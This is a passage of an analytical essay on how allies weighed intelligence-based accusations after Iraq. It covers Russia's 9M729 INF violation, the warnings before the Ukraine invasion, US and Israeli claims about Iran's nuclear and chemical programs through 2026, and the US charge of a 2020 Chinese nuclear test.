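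### Two kinds of flight test

Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave that explanation in November 2018 in ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The statement describes two sets of tests that could each have passed as legal.

The treaty let a country test a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had first flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Viewed separately, the first tests might have looked like work on a naval missile and the second like work on a short-range army missile. Together, they gave Russia a missile that could be launched from a truck and fly farther than the treaty allowed.

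The accusation therefore depended on whether Russia had used the same missile in both sets of tests. The 9M729 closely resembled other missiles from the same design bureau, and Russia was testing permitted missiles at the same site. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that proving it was the same missile would have required advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Publishing such data would have shown Russia which signals the United States could intercept.

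Coats said that for five years Russia had denied any violation, made accusations of its own and demanded more information, partly to find out how the Americans had detected the tests. An innocent government would also have asked for evidence, but Russia changed its account. It denied that the missile existed until Washington published its name, then acknowledged the missile and said its range was legal. Russia could not easily claim that it had not known which missile the Americans meant, because they had given it detailed information about the flights. Russia never answered their questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

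On 23 January 2019 the Russian defense ministry showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a launch tube for the 9M729. American officials did not attend. A general told the attachés that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, slightly less than an older missile's, because it carried a heavier warhead.

The display could not establish the missile's range, which depends on its engine and fuel capacity, because visitors could not see either through the closed tube. Even a demonstration flight of 480 kilometres would have shown only that the missile could fly at least that far. To settle the question, Russia would have had to let experts examine the missile or explain the earlier flights. NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) records that NATO and Russia discussed the violation again two days after the display,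 without result. The United States suspended its obligations in early February, and the treaty ended that August.

Physical evidence of the missile's range emerged only after the treaty had ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. These claims come from a country at war with Russia, and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019. Still, the reported distance is two and a half times the maximum range Russia had claimed.

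### What moved the allies

NATO's wording became firmer between July and December 2018. In July the allies said that, without a credible answer from Russia, the most plausible assessment was that it was violating the treaty. In the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* of 4 December, published by the UK government, the ministers said they had "concluded" that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and they strongly supported the American finding of a material breach. According to NATO, Jens Stoltenberg, the alliance's secretary-general, said all the allies had reached this conclusion.

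The July wording resembled the case against Iraq because the allies treated a state's failure to explain itself as evidence of guilt. But Russia could answer much more easily, because it still had the missile and presumably its test data, whereas Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons and many of its records.

American intelligence probably accounts for part of the change between July and December. Washington reportedly shared some of its evidence with European allies, according to The Diplomat. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports that, a week before the joint finding, Coats announced he was going to Brussels to brief NATO defense and intelligence officials. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase*, on Johnson's Russia List, reports that his public statement also gave significantly more evidence than the government had released since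 2014. But the public record does not show what the allies had seen privately before then, so it is unclear whether new evidence persuaded them in November.

At least one ally, the Netherlands, said it had checked for itself. On 27 November its foreign and defense ministers wrote to parliament that the country could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the missile and was introducing it (translation from The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty*, 2018). Their letter, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), also cites Russia's changing account.

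Two days later Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, a member of parliament, asked whether the Dutch services had collected the intelligence themselves or had verified intelligence from someone else. The value of this confirmation depends on the answer. Foreign Minister Stef Blok said only that they had information of their own. He declined to say more because it would reveal how the services worked, according to the debate's official record, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019).

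A second accusation should raise belief in a state's guilt much more if it is independent than if it repeats the first. In the earlier invented example, an accuser charges 80 percent of guilty states and 10 percent of innocent ones, and its accusation raises belief in a state's guilt from 20 percent to 67 percent. Suppose a second government has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. Both governments would then accuse 64 percent of guilty states but only 1 percent of innocent ones, so if both accuse a state, belief in its guilt should rise to 94 percent. If the second government only repeats the first one's conclusion, belief should stay at 67 percent. If it reexamines the first one's data, belief should fall somewhere between these figures, because it might catch a mistake in the analysis, but false data, such as Curveball's reports, could mislead both governments.

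The Dutch statement is still better evidence than a simple declaration of support. The ministers put their own services' reputation behind it and told parliament it would be the basis for Dutch policy. They also confirmed the violation even though they wanted to keep the treaty and doing so gave Washington a stronger justification for leaving it.

Alliance politics best explains the timing. President Trump had announced in October that he would withdraw from the treaty. Blok told parliament that the Netherlands had disclosed its finding because the treaty was now on the political agenda, including at NATO's coming meeting. He said the allies' first task there was to show unity. On the day of the joint finding, the United States said it would suspend the treaty unless Russia complied within 60 days. European governments that wanted to save the treaty could therefore endorse the accusation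 and gain some time for diplomacy.

A government with no evidence of its own may have signed the December statement out of a wish for unity. But Russia's 2017 admission that it had a missile it had previously said did not exist was separate evidence, which every ally could weigh without trusting American intelligence. The allies' slow acceptance is also weak evidence that Iraq had made them distrustful, because the Americans published few details for most of those four years. Governments would have had reason to hesitate even if the Iraq accusation had been correct.

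### The warnings before the invasion

Three years later, American officials again had to persuade NATO about Russia, this time about its plans for Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (2026), by Frank Leith Jones, a scholar associated with the US Army War College, reconstructs the campaign. According to Jones, President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in early November 2021 to warn Vladimir Putin against invading. Burns came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack.

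In mid-November Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of the 30 NATO countries. The British, Canadian and Baltic ambassadors accepted her assessment. French and German officials asked why Russia would invade and pointed out that it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had assembled. Others thought the troops were there for an exercise or to frighten Ukraine. The Americans and British provided more evidence, but France and Germany remained unconvinced. The Americans withheld much of the raw intelligence to protect their sources.

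After about a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. A government that thinks an invasion only 20 percent likely still has good reason to prepare sanctions, because being caught unready would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Unlike the invasion of Iraq, a NATO sanctions plan could be dropped if the intelligence proved wrong.

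Biden also decided to declassify some of the intelligence. His staff proposed items for release, and intelligence officials decided which they could disclose without exposing their sources and methods. Most of the releases came from the United States, but Britain made some of its own.

| Date | What the governments disclosed | What the invasion showed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts early in 2022, with as many as 175,000 troops | Russia attacked from several directions on 24 February |
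| 14 January 2022 | Russia had positioned operatives to stage a fake attack in eastern Ukraine and blame the Ukrainians | It did not show whether the operatives existed |
| 20 and 22 January | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain named a former member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible leader | Russian troops failed to take Kyiv, so it did not show whom they would have installed |
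| 3 February | Russia planned a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and actors playing mourners | It did not show whether Russia had planned the video |
| 11 February | The invasion could begin "any day now" | It began 13 days later |

Outsiders could check some of this, because commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the Russian camps and people posted videos of military trains. When Russia said in mid-February that it was withdrawing troops, American officials replied that it had added perhaps 7,000. But as The Intercept (2022) pointed out, the buildup was much easier to monitor than Putin's intentions. The allies could all see the troops but disagreed about what they were for, much as US agencies had once disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes.

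Accepting the claims about staged attacks required more trust. When a State Department spokesman described the fake video on 3 February, Associated Press reporter Matt Lee pressed him for evidence and brought up Iraq's weapons. The spokesman answered that the information he had just declassified was the evidence. Britain made the claim more credible by saying that its own analysis supported it, but neither government published anything the public could examine. The claim was also hard to disprove, because if no video appeared, American officials could say that exposing the plan had prevented it.

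Repeated warnings also risked looking like false alarms. American officials told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, and when that day passed without one, Russia's defenders mocked them. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a commentary from a British defense institute, notes that critics had compared the warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf. An intelligence service can know that an army is ready to attack without knowing the date, because a leader can postpone the order until the last few hours.

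### Why France and Germany doubted

Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. French analysts were right about the cost but assumed that Putin would see it as they did. US analysts had made a similar error about Saddam Hussein when they assumed that a leader with no banned weapons would cooperate fully with inspectors. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia had not yet decided whether to attack. He was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

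Oana Lungescu, NATO's spokesperson at the time, has said that faulty American information about Iraq also caused some of the skepticism, according to RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025). She was well placed to know, but she did not say which governments she meant or how much of their skepticism came from Iraq.

The Iraq failure does not explain well which governments doubted the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Britain had made the same false accusation in 2003, and its Parliament had refused to support strikes on Syria in 2013, yet it was among the first to believe the warning. Its intelligence services had their own information about Russia's plans. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had more reason than anyone to take the threat seriously, but he was skeptical. He found the early warnings too vague and feared that public alarm would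 damage the economy. France and Germany had raised specific military objections to the forecast, so they might have doubted it even without the Iraq failure.

### Blinken at the Security Council

On 17 February 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that Russia's troops were preparing to attack Ukraine "in the coming days". He said that Russia would first manufacture a pretext, perhaps a fake or real chemical attack, and that its targets included Kyiv.

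Blinken then acknowledged that some people doubted his information because they remembered "previous instances where intelligence ultimately did not bear out", according to the transcript published by Rev (2022). He told them, "I am here today not to start a war, but to prevent one." He did not name Iraq in that passage, but Local 10's *UN council backs talk but no Russia pledge against invasion* (2022) treated the remark about past intelligence as an allusion to Powell's 2003 speech in the same chamber.

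Biden had ruled out fighting Russia over Ukraine, so someone who believed that American leaders had lied in 2003 to justify a war had less reason to suspect the same motive this time. A listener could still have suspected Blinken of exaggerating to unite NATO, and his stated motive was no evidence that his sources were better than Powell's.

According to the UN's summary, Russia's representative urged the Council to avoid speculation about an invasion, which his government had "firmly and repeatedly denied". Other members called for diplomacy. Blinken said that if Russia did not invade, the United States would gladly accept criticism for having been wrong. In that case, it would have been hard to tell whether the warnings had been wrong or had changed Putin's mind. Russia invaded seven days later.

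### How much trust the warning restored

Blinken's speech forecast an act that everyone would see within days, whereas a compliance accusation concerns something that a state may be able to hide for years. Confirmation took eight years for North Korea's centrifuges and eighteen for Syria's reactor. An audience can therefore judge an agency's forecasts quickly but may wait many years to judge its compliance accusations.

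The correct forecast improved the standing of American intelligence on Russia. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the US National Defense University, judged the disclosures "decidedly successful" at easing allies' doubts and preparing a collective response. France's chief of military intelligence lost his job the month after the invasion, reportedly because of inadequate briefings on the threat. Kahl later conceded that the British and American services had been a little more courageous in their assessments. The allies' quick agreement on sanctions is weaker evidence of renewed trust, because by then they could see the invasion for themselves.

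The same episode is also a reason to limit that trust. American military leaders knew a great deal about Russia's plans but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall, because they misjudged how well Russia's army would fight and how strongly the Ukrainians would resist. An agency can be very reliable on one question about a country and unreliable on another in the same month. Its knowledge of Russian invasion plans is therefore weak evidence that it can find a hidden weapons program elsewhere, where it may have no comparable source.

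Governments also cannot always repeat the method. Jones doubts that public disclosure of intelligence will become normal practice, because each release helps the adversary work out who or what the United States is watching. Outsiders would also find it harder to check a claim about a hidden laboratory than one about 150,000 soldiers gathered in open fields, where commercial satellites can photograph them.

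A later accusation against Russia suggests that allied governments still saw value in confirming American claims themselves. In May 2024 the State Department said that Russia had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention by using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. In July 2025 two Dutch intelligence services and Germany's BND announced that they could confirm its use and warned that Russia was using chemical weapons more often, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The BND had supplied Curveball's reports to the Americans a quarter of a century earlier. This time three services from two countries, including the BND, supported the same finding, which is more reassuring to the extent that each had its own evidence.

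## Iran: from suspected weapons work to the accusations of 2026

In August 2002, seven weeks before US agencies finished their estimate on Iraq, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA investigated, and reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear work from it for 18 years.

Iran said the plant was for reactor fuel. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so later accusations against Iran have often been about its leaders' intentions rather than whether a building existed.

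### The documents on weapons work

In July 2005 American officials in Vienna showed IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei and his senior staff a selection from more than a thousand pages of Iranian documents. They said the pages came from a laptop computer taken out of Iran. The documents described three kinds of work, which the IAEA came to call the "alleged studies":

- converting uranium into "green salt", a compound used on the way to enrichment
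- testing high explosives and very precise detonators
- redesigning the nose cone of the Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload

Each of the three projects had a possible innocent use, and the missile papers did not describe the payload as nuclear. The case for a weapons program rested on links between the projects, such as shared names and correspondence, which suggested that one military organization was running all three.

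Iran said the documents were forgeries. It did not dispute that some of the people and workshops were real, but said their work was civilian or concerned conventional weapons. It also complained that it could not respond to documents it had not been given. The IAEA agreed that this was a problem. The agency had received much of the material only electronically, and the governments that supplied it would not let the agency give Iran copies.

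Nobody has publicly established how the documents left Iran. Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, told the journalist Gareth Porter in 2013 that Germany's BND had obtained them from a member of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Iran's government. Voigt said BND officials distrusted the source and contacted him in November 2004 because Powell had just spoken publicly about Iranian work on a missile warhead and they feared a repeat of Curveball. Porter concluded that Israel had forged the papers.

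Porter also argued that the drawings showed an old Shahab-3 nose cone that Iran was already replacing. That would be a strange mistake for the missile's real engineers, but a secret team might have been working from an older design. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph said to come from Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion. Two physicists showed that its curves were inconsistent by orders of magnitude, an error that either a forger or a careless scientist could have made. Neither objection was as strong a sign of forgery as the wrong weekday in the Niger documents.

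ElBaradei remained cautious, saying in 2009 that if the information was real, Iran had probably worked on weapons, and that he would underline the "if" three times. His successor, Yukiya Amano, published a much firmer assessment in November 2011. The IAEA now judged the information "overall, credible" and said that more than ten countries had contributed to it. The agency had also interviewed a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran, and had used its own inspections and procurement records.

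Critics noted that an American diplomat had described Amano in a leaked 2009 cable as "solidly in the U.S. court" on Iran. Allies also pass intelligence to one another, so the ten governments may not have been ten independent sources. The evidence from interviews and inspections was more valuable because the IAEA had gathered it directly.

The IAEA concluded in 2011 that Iran had run a structured program of weapons-related work until late 2003, when its leaders ordered a halt, and that some of the work might have continued. Its final assessment, in December 2015, was more limited than either side had wanted. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and done some further work afterwards, but had not got beyond studying feasibility and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. Its board closed the inquiry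 that month, as Iran and six world powers prepared to carry out their 2015 nuclear agreement.

Better evidence arrived in January 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about 55,000 pages of nuclear records and a similar number of computer files. Israel chose what to publish, but inspectors could test some of it. From 2019 they took samples at places Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three of these places had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. People who suspected that the laptop documents were forgeries like the Niger ones had been reasonable to ask where the laptop came from, but they were wrong on the main question of whether Iran had once worked on a bomb.

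### The 2007 estimate

US intelligence agencies had meanwhile changed their own view. In May 2005 they wrote with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. On 3 December 2007 they published the main judgments of a new NIE, which began by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003.

The agencies had spent more than a year on the estimate, compared with about three weeks for the one on Iraq. They had nearly finished it in mid-2007 when new intelligence arrived, reportedly including intercepted conversations and notes in which Iranian officers complained about the halt. The Washington Post reported that the CIA set up a team to consider whether Iran had planted this information.

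Several other changes answered criticisms of the Iraq estimate. The agencies that collected the intelligence now had to submit formal assessments of their sources' credibility, which nobody had done properly for Curveball. The published text distinguished how likely something was from how good the evidence for it was, and stated that even a high-confidence judgment "is not a fact or a certainty". It included a table showing how its conclusions differed from those of 2005.

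| Judgment in December 2007 | Stated confidence | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Iran halted its weapons program in fall 2003 | High, though two agencies had only moderate confidence that the whole program had stopped | The IAEA also reported a halt order in late 2003. The stolen archive shows officials planning to continue some of the work elsewhere |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate | The IAEA found some activities up to 2009, but no coordinated program |
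| Secret enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and not resumed by mid-2007 | None given | Iran was preparing or about to prepare a secret enrichment plant at Fordow |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon | Moderate to high | Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, far above the level that power reactors use |

Critics said the agencies had overcorrected. President Bush wondered in *Decision Points* whether they had tried so hard not to repeat the Iraq mistake that they underestimated Iran. He also said the estimate limited his military options, because he could not explain attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons program.

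The timing weakens the simplest version of that charge. The agencies' 2005 estimate was still highly confident about Iran's intentions, two years after the failure in Iraq and only weeks after the Silberman–Robb commission had criticized them for it. If shame over Iraq had made them timid, it should have shown in that estimate. New intelligence better explains why they changed their minds in 2007, and the IAEA later reached much the same conclusion about the halt.

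The criticism of the wording is stronger. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded the enrichment Iran was openly doing at Natanz. A reader who skipped the footnote could think that Iran had given up the whole effort, including producing the uranium, which is the hardest part of making a bomb. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2008 that he would have chosen different wording, and that Iran had stopped perhaps the least significant part of its program.

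The Iraq failure probably also affected the decision to publish. McConnell had said in October that he did not intend to release such judgments. His deputy explained the exception by saying that the agencies' understanding had changed since their earlier public statements and the public record should be accurate. The disclosure weakened the case for bombing Iran, but diplomatic pressure continued. In March 2008 the Security Council imposed a third round of sanctions by 14 votes to none, with Indonesia abstaining.

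### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later President Obama, French President Nicolas Sarkozy and British Prime Minister Gordon Brown jointly accused Iran in Pittsburgh of having hidden the plant for years. It was inside a mountain on a military base at Fordow, near Qom. American officials said their agencies had been watching the site for several years, and that Iran had written its letter only after learning that the agencies knew about it.

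Obama said Fordow's size was "inconsistent with a peaceful program", and the arithmetic supports him. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and each of Iran's machines did roughly one unit of enrichment work a year. Fuel for a large power reactor takes about 100,000 units a year, so Fordow would have needed more than 30 years to produce one year's supply. Material for a bomb takes about 5,000 units if the plant starts with natural uranium, so Fordow could have made enough for one in about 20 months, and several times faster if it started with low-enriched uranium from Natanz.

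Iran replied that it had wanted a protected plant in case somebody bombed Natanz. The United States and Israel had both refused to rule that out. Iran's explanation was plausible, and in June 2025 both countries did bomb its nuclear sites. But a plant of that size would not have been useful for fueling power stations, even as a reserve.

Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about whether Iran had broken the rules. Iran said it did not have to declare a plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA said that Iran had agreed in 2003 to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and could not withdraw from that commitment on its own.

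Inspectors visited Fordow on 26 and 27 October and found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges installed. Iran said it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, but satellite pictures showed construction there in 2006 and earlier. The IAEA wrote that Iran's failure to declare the plant reduced its confidence that there were no other undeclared plants. On 27 November its board voted 25 to 3, with six abstentions, to criticize Iran and demand that it stop building the plant. Russia and China voted in favor.

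Russia and China had both asked for more inspections when Powell presented his case in 2003, and both would vote against referring Syria's reactor to the Security Council in 2011. They accepted the charge about Fordow mainly because they had to take very little of it on Washington's word. Iran had confirmed that the plant existed, and the accusers had named a site that inspectors could reach within weeks. The support of France, which had opposed the invasion of Iraq, also helped. The accusers were asking for talks and possibly sanctions, so a government could agree with them without endorsing a war.

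Iran wrote its letter first, so the three leaders may not deserve all the credit for this. Nobody knows how Russia and China would have reacted if Iran had denied everything and closed the tunnels.

### When the president disagreed with his agencies

By 2025 the disagreement was between the American president and his own intelligence agencies. On 25 March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

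On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations, largely because of its answers about the old undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day and said Iran was close to a bomb. Asked about Gabbard's testimony, President Trump said, "I don't care what she said," and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then wrote that the press had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. American aircraft bombed Fordow and two other sites on 22 June.

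Both statements could be true, because one described a decision and the other a capability. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA's measure put at enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. But having that stock did not prove that Iran had decided to build weapons. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that week that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

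Trump and the agencies disagreed again, this time about the results of the bombing. He said it had obliterated the sites, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early report, which was leaked, that it had delayed the program by only a few months. The CIA's director then said that new intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. Iran restricted inspections after the attack, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60 percent was. Outsiders therefore had to depend more on what the American and Israeli governments told them.

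The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Gabbard wrote in her statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium. She left that passage out when she spoke. When senators asked whether the threat had been imminent, she said only the president could determine that. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had resigned the day before, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat and comparing the case for this war with the case for invading Iraq.

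In 2002 officials had left the qualifications out of an estimate that was already wrong, whereas in 2025 the agencies published a cautious judgment and the president rejected it. The agencies' new methods could not prevent that, since he was free to ignore their findings. A foreign government weighing American claims about Iran now had to decide whether to believe the agencies or the president.

### The chemical weapons claims of November 2026

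The next accusations came during a lull in the war and concerned chemical weapons. On 3 November The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officials had told their American counterparts that Iran was considering a chemical attack. They said Iran was advancing technology for putting chemical weapons on missiles and might smuggle them into Israel or other countries. They called the chemical threat more urgent than the nuclear one.

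After Iraq attacked Iranian troops with gas in the 1980s, Iran developed its own chemical weapons program, which it says it ended after the war. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In 2018 the United States accused it of submitting an incomplete declaration, partly because Iran had not reported sending chemical munitions to Libya in the 1980s. Libya's new government had found mustard shells and bombs in 2011 that American officials traced to Iran. These munitions are physical evidence of an omission, but they do not show that Iran has a stockpile now, just as Iraq's missing bombs did not show that Iraq still had one.

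More recent American claims concerned research. In 2024 the US sanctioned an Iranian research company over work that could be used in chemical weapons, according to Último Segundo's *O que há por trás do alerta de Israel sobre armas químicas* (2026). That year's US threat assessment said that Iran probably aimed to continue research on chemical and biological agents. IBTimes UK's *US Officials Fear Netanyahu Chemical Weapons Claim* points out that this does not prove Iran has a usable arsenal. The OPCW has never published a finding that it does, according to Vestnik Kavkaza, a Russian news site.

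Israeli ministers have described Iran's supposed chemical weapons program inconsistently. In July, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the American channel Newsmax that the Iranians "definitely have chemical weapons". On 24 November, his defense minister, Israel Katz, told reporters that Iran had begun developing and producing them (Israel National News, *Iran denies chemical weapons program following Israeli minister's warning*). At about the same time, Katz conceded that Iran could not yet attack Israel with them (World Israel News, *Katz warns Iran developing lethal chemical weapons, says IDF ready to act*, 2026). On 3 December, he warned that chemical missiles could kill tens or even hundreds of thousands of Israeli civilians.

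The statements can be reconciled if Iran has some chemical agent but no working warhead. According to Outlook India's *Iran's Chemical Weapons Threat*, weapons experts and American officials told The New York Times that fitting a chemical weapon to a ballistic missile is not especially difficult, but spreading the agent effectively over a target is. Israel has not published enough for outsiders to judge how far Iran has got. Meir Javedanfar, who teaches Iranian politics at Reichman University in Israel, noted that Israel had not identified the substances, the production sites or the method of turning them into weapons.

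Separately, CNN reported on 16 November that, according to American intelligence, Iran was planning a possible attack in Washington with a chemical weapon or a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The sources described this as an effort to give Iran options rather than evidence of an imminent attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio says ‘no imminent threat’ to US*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called some of CNN's sources liars but said their account might be "half true". Trump said he took the report very seriously, according to The Straits Times' *Rubio says no imminent threat to Washington*. The next day Fox News broadcast an interview in which he said there was "indication that Iran is looking at gases, looking at bio", because the United States had blocked its way to nuclear weapons.

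On 19 November, Iran's foreign ministry responded by comparing the accusations to those made against Iraq. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, recalled the vial that Powell had held up at the Security Council and accused Washington of following "the same fraudulent script", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*. He asked whether the world had learned anything from 2003. His response, like any accused state's denial, is not evidence of what Iranian laboratories are or aren't doing.

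### Doubters who were not defending Iran

A regional official told The New York Times that Israeli representatives had briefed Gulf governments about alleged Iranian work on chemical weapons without giving evidence, and that those governments considered the claims "unserious". Some American officials suspected that Netanyahu wanted to draw the United States back into large-scale fighting, and the dispute reminded some of them of 2002.

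All of these doubters had other reasons to be skeptical, and they were not all doubting the same thing.

| Who | What they doubted | Other reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf governments | Israel's evidence that Iran was making chemical weapons usable | Iran had fired on Gulf states during the war, so they had little reason to protect it, but they feared more attacks |
| Some US officials | Whether Iran's leaders would use the weapons, and Netanyahu's motives | The war was unpopular in the United States |
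| President Trump | Whether the threat was imminent | His party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections |
| Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival | Whether Israel had to act before forming a new government | A new war could have kept him from becoming prime minister |

The American doubts were narrower than the comparison with 2002 suggests. According to Outlook India's summary of the newspaper's report, US agencies had little debate over whether Iran was developing chemical weapons, but disagreed about whether its leaders would ever use them, particularly if nobody attacked Iran again. The agencies' agreement is some evidence that Iran was developing the weapons, but they also agreed in 2002 that Iraq had chemical weapons. The published accounts do not say how much of their confidence comes from their own sources and how much from Israel's.

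Netanyahu's coalition had lost its majority in October's election, and another round of fighting could have helped him form an emergency government, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected*. Officials from two Middle Eastern countries said he had asked for American permission to attack at the end of November and the Trump administration had discouraged him. His office called the report "fake news". His political motive is a good reason to ask for the evidence, though his intelligence could still be accurate.

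Trump told Ravid (2026), in *Trump to Axios*, on 29 November that Netanyahu claimed Iran was trying to develop chemical weapons, but Trump doubted that the threat was imminent. He had not approved a strike. Israel's Channel 12 later reported that Eisenkot, a former general who had been officially briefed on Iran, told Trump by phone that chemical weapons would take more than weeks to develop and that the uranium was more urgent. Trump reportedly said he and his team agreed. Berman's *Trump to Eisenkot* notes that the report was unsourced, so the exact words are uncertain, but Trump's reported response is consistent with his earlier public statements.

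Israel's preparations suggest less alarm than its ministers expressed. In early November, Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* (2026) reported no special preparations on the home front. Javedanfar said the Israeli military did not appear to consider the threat imminent enough to justify a new war. A government might delay such preparations to avoid a panic or protect a source, so this is weak evidence against the program itself, though better evidence against the claim of urgency.

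None of this rules out an Iranian chemical weapons program, and the accusation remained unresolved in early December 2026. On 2 December Rubio said the United States saw no need for military action "at this stage", according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Trump had said he would wait until the new year to decide what to do about Iran.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Israel cannot request one because it signed the convention but never ratified it. The United States can, but it would have to name a site, and a wrong choice would help Iran. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years.

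Inspectors would also face practical problems that did not exist before the war. Iran says American and Israeli attacks damaged several of the chemical plants it had declared to the OPCW, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran world's biggest victim of chemical weapons*. The OPCW is short of money, largely because the United States has not paid its contributions, according to a Reuters report cited in Press TV's *Araghchi* (2026). The head of the OPCW has told Iran's deputy foreign minister that she would like to visit Iran, but a visit would not settle the matter because Iran could choose what to show her. Inspectors would need access to the places Israel suspects, which Iran's foreign minister says include pharmaceutical factories.

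## China: the alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have both signed it but not ratified it, and it cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it. Until then, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. But the CTBTO already runs a worldwide network of sensors, so outsiders could compare the accusation with measurements that the United States did not control.

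### What American officials said

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. DiNanno (2026) said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that China had set off nuclear explosions and prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons". A test's yield is the energy it releases, measured in tons of TNT. He said China had conducted one test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", a way of muffling an underground blast.

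The sentence about yields referred to preparations for large tests, but it was easy to misread as saying that China had conducted them. ThePrint's *US accuses China of secret nuclear test in 2020* (2026) reported that some of the tests had yields in the hundreds of tons, and *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) gave Chinese readers the same impression. When a reporter later asked whether China had carried out any test that large, an American official said he had no more information.

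That official was Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state and nuclear engineer, who gave further details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), he said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. It came from near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He ruled out an earthquake and a mining blast, in which workers fire a row of charges one after another.

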